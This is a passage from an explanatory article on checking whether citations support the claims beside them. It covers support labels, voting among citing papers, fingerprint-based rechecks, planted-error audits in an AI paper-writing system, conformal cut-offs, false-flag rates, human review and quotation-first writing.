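The comparison of strength needs its own questions because judges given an ordinary prompt often overlook it. Li and colleagues ask separately about scope, meaning whether the claim applies a result outside the group or setting it came from, and about whether the study's design and statistics justify the kind of evidence claimed. The sleep claim fails on scope, but "helps" is fair because the trial assigned people at random. If the source had been a survey, "helps" would have needed correcting too.

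### Recording the result

Haan uses four labels, each with its own remedy.

| Label | Meaning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The claim matches the source in content and context | None |
| Partially supported | The source contains the main point, but the claim drops a qualification | Restore the missing detail |
| Unsupported | The source lacks or contradicts the claim, or the claim seriously misrepresents it | Remove or rewrite the claim, or find another source |
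| Uncertain | The claim or the evidence is too unclear to judge | Reread the evidence, then clarify the claim or drop the citation |

The sleep claim is partially supported. A corrected version would be "A 2021 trial found that an online sleep course helped office workers fall asleep about 12 minutes faster."

The "uncertain" label is too broad. Haan's example is a claim that vitamin D "prevents all cases of osteoporosis", with a source that describes varying effectiveness. That source is enough to show that the claim is overstated. The fourth label would be more useful if it were called "not checkable" and kept for sources that the checker can't read.

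Programs do not yet assign these labels reliably. Haan's best models chose the reference label for 66% of 112 test citations. GPT-4.1 supplied the reference labels without human review, so this figure measures agreement with GPT-4.1's labels.

### Sources behind a paywall

When BibAgent can't read a source, it collects open-access papers that cite the source and groups their statements about it by subject. It weights each group by the papers' citation counts and the standing of their journals. A group counts as +1 if it supports the claim, −1 if it contradicts the claim, and 0 if it is neutral.

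> score = sum of (vote × weight), where the weights add up to 1

The program accepts the claim if the score is above 0.3 and rejects it if the score is below −0.3. For example, if the groups weighted 0.5 and 0.3 support the claim and the group weighted 0.2 contradicts it, the score is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the program accepts the claim. If the group weighted 0.3 were neutral instead, the score would be exactly 0.3 and the program would give no verdict. It also gives no verdict when fewer than six open papers cite the source.

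With this method, GPT-5 detected and correctly explained 80.3% of the simpler miscitations in the benchmark, compared with 36.2% when it searched the web instead. A miscitation counted towards these figures if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

A vote among citing papers measures what other authors believe a source contains, and they can all be wrong in the same way, as many were about the 1980 letter on opioid addiction. A vote among the papers citing that letter could have supported the error, and weighting the votes by citations could have increased that support. The benchmark is unlikely to reveal this problem because its sources date from 2024 and 2025, so misreadings have had little time to spread. A vote can help a checker decide which paywalled sources to obtain first, but the right label for a claim is "not checkable" until someone reads its source.

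### Checking again after a change

The sleep claim would have passed a check before the edit. Few checking systems recheck a claim after someone changes it, so a record of that first check would now be falsely reassuring.

A program can detect when a claim or its source has changed by storing a fingerprint of each, like the checksum in the bot proposed for Wikipedia. Changing "12" to "20" in the claim changes its fingerprint and triggers a new check. The Wikipedia bot would store a checksum for the sentence only, so it would not detect a change in the source. For a web page, the fingerprint should cover the article's text and leave out advertisements and menus. If the source has changed, comparing it with the stored passage shows whether the deciding evidence is still there.

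The fingerprint must also stay the same after harmless changes. *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a team of 30 AI agents that writes scientific papers and recalculates the numbers at every edit. Its final check once flagged nine references as altered because an agent had corrected details such as dashes and an accent. Nguyen and Bagci then stopped comparing raw text and instead compared fingerprints of each reference's content, such as its title, authors and year. A claim's fingerprint can ignore spacing, but it should change if any digit, minus sign or word such as "may" changes.

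AI editing makes repeated checks more important. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which leading models corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over a series of edits. The errors were sparse but severe, so a reader might miss them on a quick read.

A journal can also retract a paper without changing the text that a checker has stored. Fingerprints won't reveal this, so the program should look up each source in a list of retractions, such as the Retraction Watch database, which has more than 60,000 entries.

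### Planted errors in ScientistCrew

ScientistCrew includes two AI auditors. One compares each citing sentence with the abstract of the cited paper. The other compares claims about the study's own results with a ledger of what the data support, how strongly, and for which cases.

Nguyen and Bagci planted 11 errors in one finished paper. They made five citations point to the wrong paper and broadened six claims about the results, for example by changing "not significant at 20% noise" to "significant at every noise rate". The auditors flagged all 11 errors in each of three runs. Over the three runs, they raised two false alarms on 19 unaltered claims and none on six unaltered citations.

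Eleven errors are too few to establish a precise catch rate. Even if they were a random sample, catching all 11 would be compatible with a true rate as low as 72% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). The three runs used the same errors, so they add little to the sample.

The result still looks much better than ForceBench's, where judges with an ordinary prompt failed to rank the supported claim higher in 47.2% of results. This is partly because several of the widened claims reversed a result or invented a measurement, whereas ForceBench often changed only a word or two. Five of the 11 errors were citations to the wrong source and six were widened claims about the paper's own data, so none was an altered claim about an outside source.

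The ledger also made the task easier because it states the scope and strength of each permitted claim, which a judge with only one passage has to infer. In the experiment by Qian and colleagues, three leading models judged 82% to 88% of citations correctly with a single direct request, and 93% to 94% when separate agents checked the text and the image of each page and a fixed rule combined their verdicts. This suggests that a structured procedure is useful by itself, but the gain is too small to explain a perfect score.

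There were few false alarms partly because Nguyen and Bagci chose unaltered sentences that the system had already judged acceptable in the original run. The auditors were therefore likely to accept them again.

The auditors did less well on mistakes that nobody had planted. Two people reviewed five finished papers and found five sentences that claimed more than the study had tested. The claim auditor caught three of them and also flagged 24 of 173 sentences that the reviewers accepted. One sentence it had passed during writing stated that wrong labels in the training data (label noise) harm "linear classifiers", but the study had tested only one kind, logistic regression. The auditor had matched the sentence to a valid entry in the ledger and overlooked the broader wording, but it flagged the sentence when it checked without the ledger.

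Nguyen and Bagci then had the ledger list what the study had not tested. The auditor caught four of the five erroneous sentences but also flagged 21 acceptable ones. The two researchers wrote this rule after seeing the five errors, so it still needs testing on new papers. A checker could easily do the same by hand, for example by writing "not tested on people in general, only on office workers" beside the sleep trial before rereading the claim.

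### A threshold that promises to catch 90%

Many verifiers give each citation a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the source is to support the claim. Someone has to choose the cut-off below which a citation is flagged. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* uses conformal calibration, which sets the cut-off to guarantee a chosen catch rate for unsupported citations.

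The method needs a set of citations already known to be unsupported. Suppose there are 99, and the aim is to catch 90% of future unsupported citations. The program sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest, uses the 90th as the cut-off, and flags any new citation that scores at or below it. If a new unsupported citation is of the same kind as the 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions before, between or after theirs. Ninety of those positions are below the cut-off, so the program has a 90% chance of flagging it.

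> position of the cut-off = (number of known unsupported citations + 1) × target catch rate, rounded up

This works even with a poor verifier, but a poor one will also flag many supported claims. The guarantee depends on the new unsupported citations resembling the known ones.

The team set the cut-off using easy mismatches, which paired an answer with an unrelated passage from the same research paper. These scored 0.20 on average, and a cut-off of 0.42 caught 90% of them. The team then tested the same cut-off on 71 harder cases, in which the passage was on the right topic but contradicted the claim. These scored 0.50 on average, and the cut-off caught only 37% of them (95% confidence interval 26% to 48%).

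Altered claims are closer to the harder cases. The sleep claim, for example, shares a subject, a date, an effect and the number 20 with its source, so it would probably score well above a passage chosen at random.

Raising the cut-off to 0.83 restored the 90% catch rate for the hard cases, but it would flag about 46% of the citations in answers from real systems. The original cut-off flagged about 3% to 6% of citations from two research agents. Supported claims in the collection that supplied the hard cases also averaged 0.83, so the verifier can't catch most of the hard cases at any cut-off without also flagging many supported claims.

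To recalibrate the cut-off, users need to label a random sample of citations from their own system, including unflagged ones. The team recommends labelling at least 200 flagged citations and recalibrating on those. Taken literally, this can't fix the problem, because every flagged citation scores at or below the old cut-off, so the new one can't be higher. If 10% of citations are unsupported, users would have to label about 2,000 to find 200 unsupported ones. Smaller samples can work, but the catch rate varies more between them.

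### How many flags are false

Even an accurate verifier can raise many false alarms when most citations are sound. Suppose 100 of a text's 1,000 citations are unsupported. The table applies the error rates that Qian and colleagues measured for AtomCite and those that *Evaluating and Guarding* reports for AttrScore and GPT-4o.

| Verifier | Unsupported claims flagged | Supported claims flagged | Share of flags that are false |
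|---|---|---|---|
| AtomCite with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 of 100 | 50 of 900 | 34% |
| AttrScore | 48 of 100 | 52 of 900 | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 92 of 100 | 486 of 900 | 84% |

AtomCite wrongly flags only 5.5% of supported claims, but there are nine times as many supported claims as unsupported ones, so a third of its flags are false. That share would be about 85% if only 1% of claims were unsupported, and about 12% if 30% were. The error rates come from different tests, so the table is not a ranking of the three verifiers.

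ScientistCrew's claim auditor shows the same effect on real text. With the improved ledger, its false flags outnumbered its correct ones 21 to 4, because only 5 of the 178 sentences were faulty.

Checking false flags takes time. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people shown three relevant passages took about 33 seconds per correct judgement. At that pace, reviewing AtomCite's 148 flags would take about 80 minutes, and GPT-4o's 578 more than five hours.

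### Where a person should decide

A person should review a flagged claim before anyone deletes or rewrites it. Qian and colleagues had their program repair a test set in which only about a third of the citations were correct. The repairs raised that share to between 87% and 90%, but the program kept only about 92% of the correct claims. At that rate, it would lose about 70 of the 900 sound claims in the 1,000-citation example. Qian and colleagues recommend human review of removals when the stakes are high. They also warn that moving a citation to another page can make a fabricated claim look well sourced. *Evaluating and Guarding* marks a failed citation as unverified and leaves the sentence in place for a person to review.

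Agreement between verifiers is a poor substitute for this review. That team ran three verifiers on 300 citations, and the verifiers mostly agreed about which ones were supported. But when one verifier flagged a citation, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time.

A program's test of its own confidence can also be too lenient. For difficult cases, BibAgent asks a model for five verdicts and sends the case to a person if fewer than 60% agree. A 3–2 split between "supported" and "miscitation" would therefore not be sent to a person, although such a close vote is a good reason for one to check.

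The reviewer should see the claim and the source before the program's verdict, because the verdict could influence their decision. Qian and colleagues used this order when they had people check 2,468 citations that an automatic rule had labelled as errors. The checkers found that 450 of them were supported.

People should also check a random sample of the claims that the program passes, to estimate how many are unsupported. In the example above, AttrScore would pass 52 unsupported claims, and reviewing only the flagged claims would find none of them. A person should check any claim that could cause serious harm, such as a drug dose or an accusation, whether or not the program flags it.

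### Writing from quotations

Writers can make checking easier by choosing the evidence first. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of methods, distinguishes systems that retrieve evidence before writing from systems that write first and look for evidence afterwards. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) includes the second approach as a test condition, in which a model answers the question and then inserts references. Writing first makes it easy to attach a source that only roughly fits.

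Software can guarantee that a quotation is exact. The method in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) limits the model's choices while it quotes, so it can only reproduce text from the document. But an exact quotation may still not support the claim beside it.

*Verifiable by Construction* measured how often exact quotations support the claims they are attached to. Fourteen models read sections of clinical guidelines and answered 222 questions, and they had to attach a word-for-word quotation to each claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied an exact quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. GPT-5-mini did best, with 78.3% of its claims fully supported.

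Most of the unsupported material was extra detail. One answer recommended low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the quotation did not include a starting time. The missing evidence was often elsewhere in the guideline. When an AI judge searched the sections that Opus 5 had read, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Longer or better-chosen quotations would fix many of the failures, and asking models to cover every point of a claim improved most of their results.

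Quoting did not prevent overstatement. For about 8% of the claims that Opus 5 backed with an exact quotation, the main fault was that the claim was stronger or broader than the quotation or presented an association as a cause. The models had already read the guidelines but wrote each sentence before its quotation, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a model had to choose the quotation first and write only what the quotation supports.

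Either way, someone still has to compare the claim with the source, because a short quotation can leave out a limit on the finding. A writer could quote the sleep trial's finding that participants "fell asleep 12 minutes faster on average" and conclude that the course does this for people in general. A judge who saw only the quotation might accept the claim, because the restriction to office workers is in another section of the paper.
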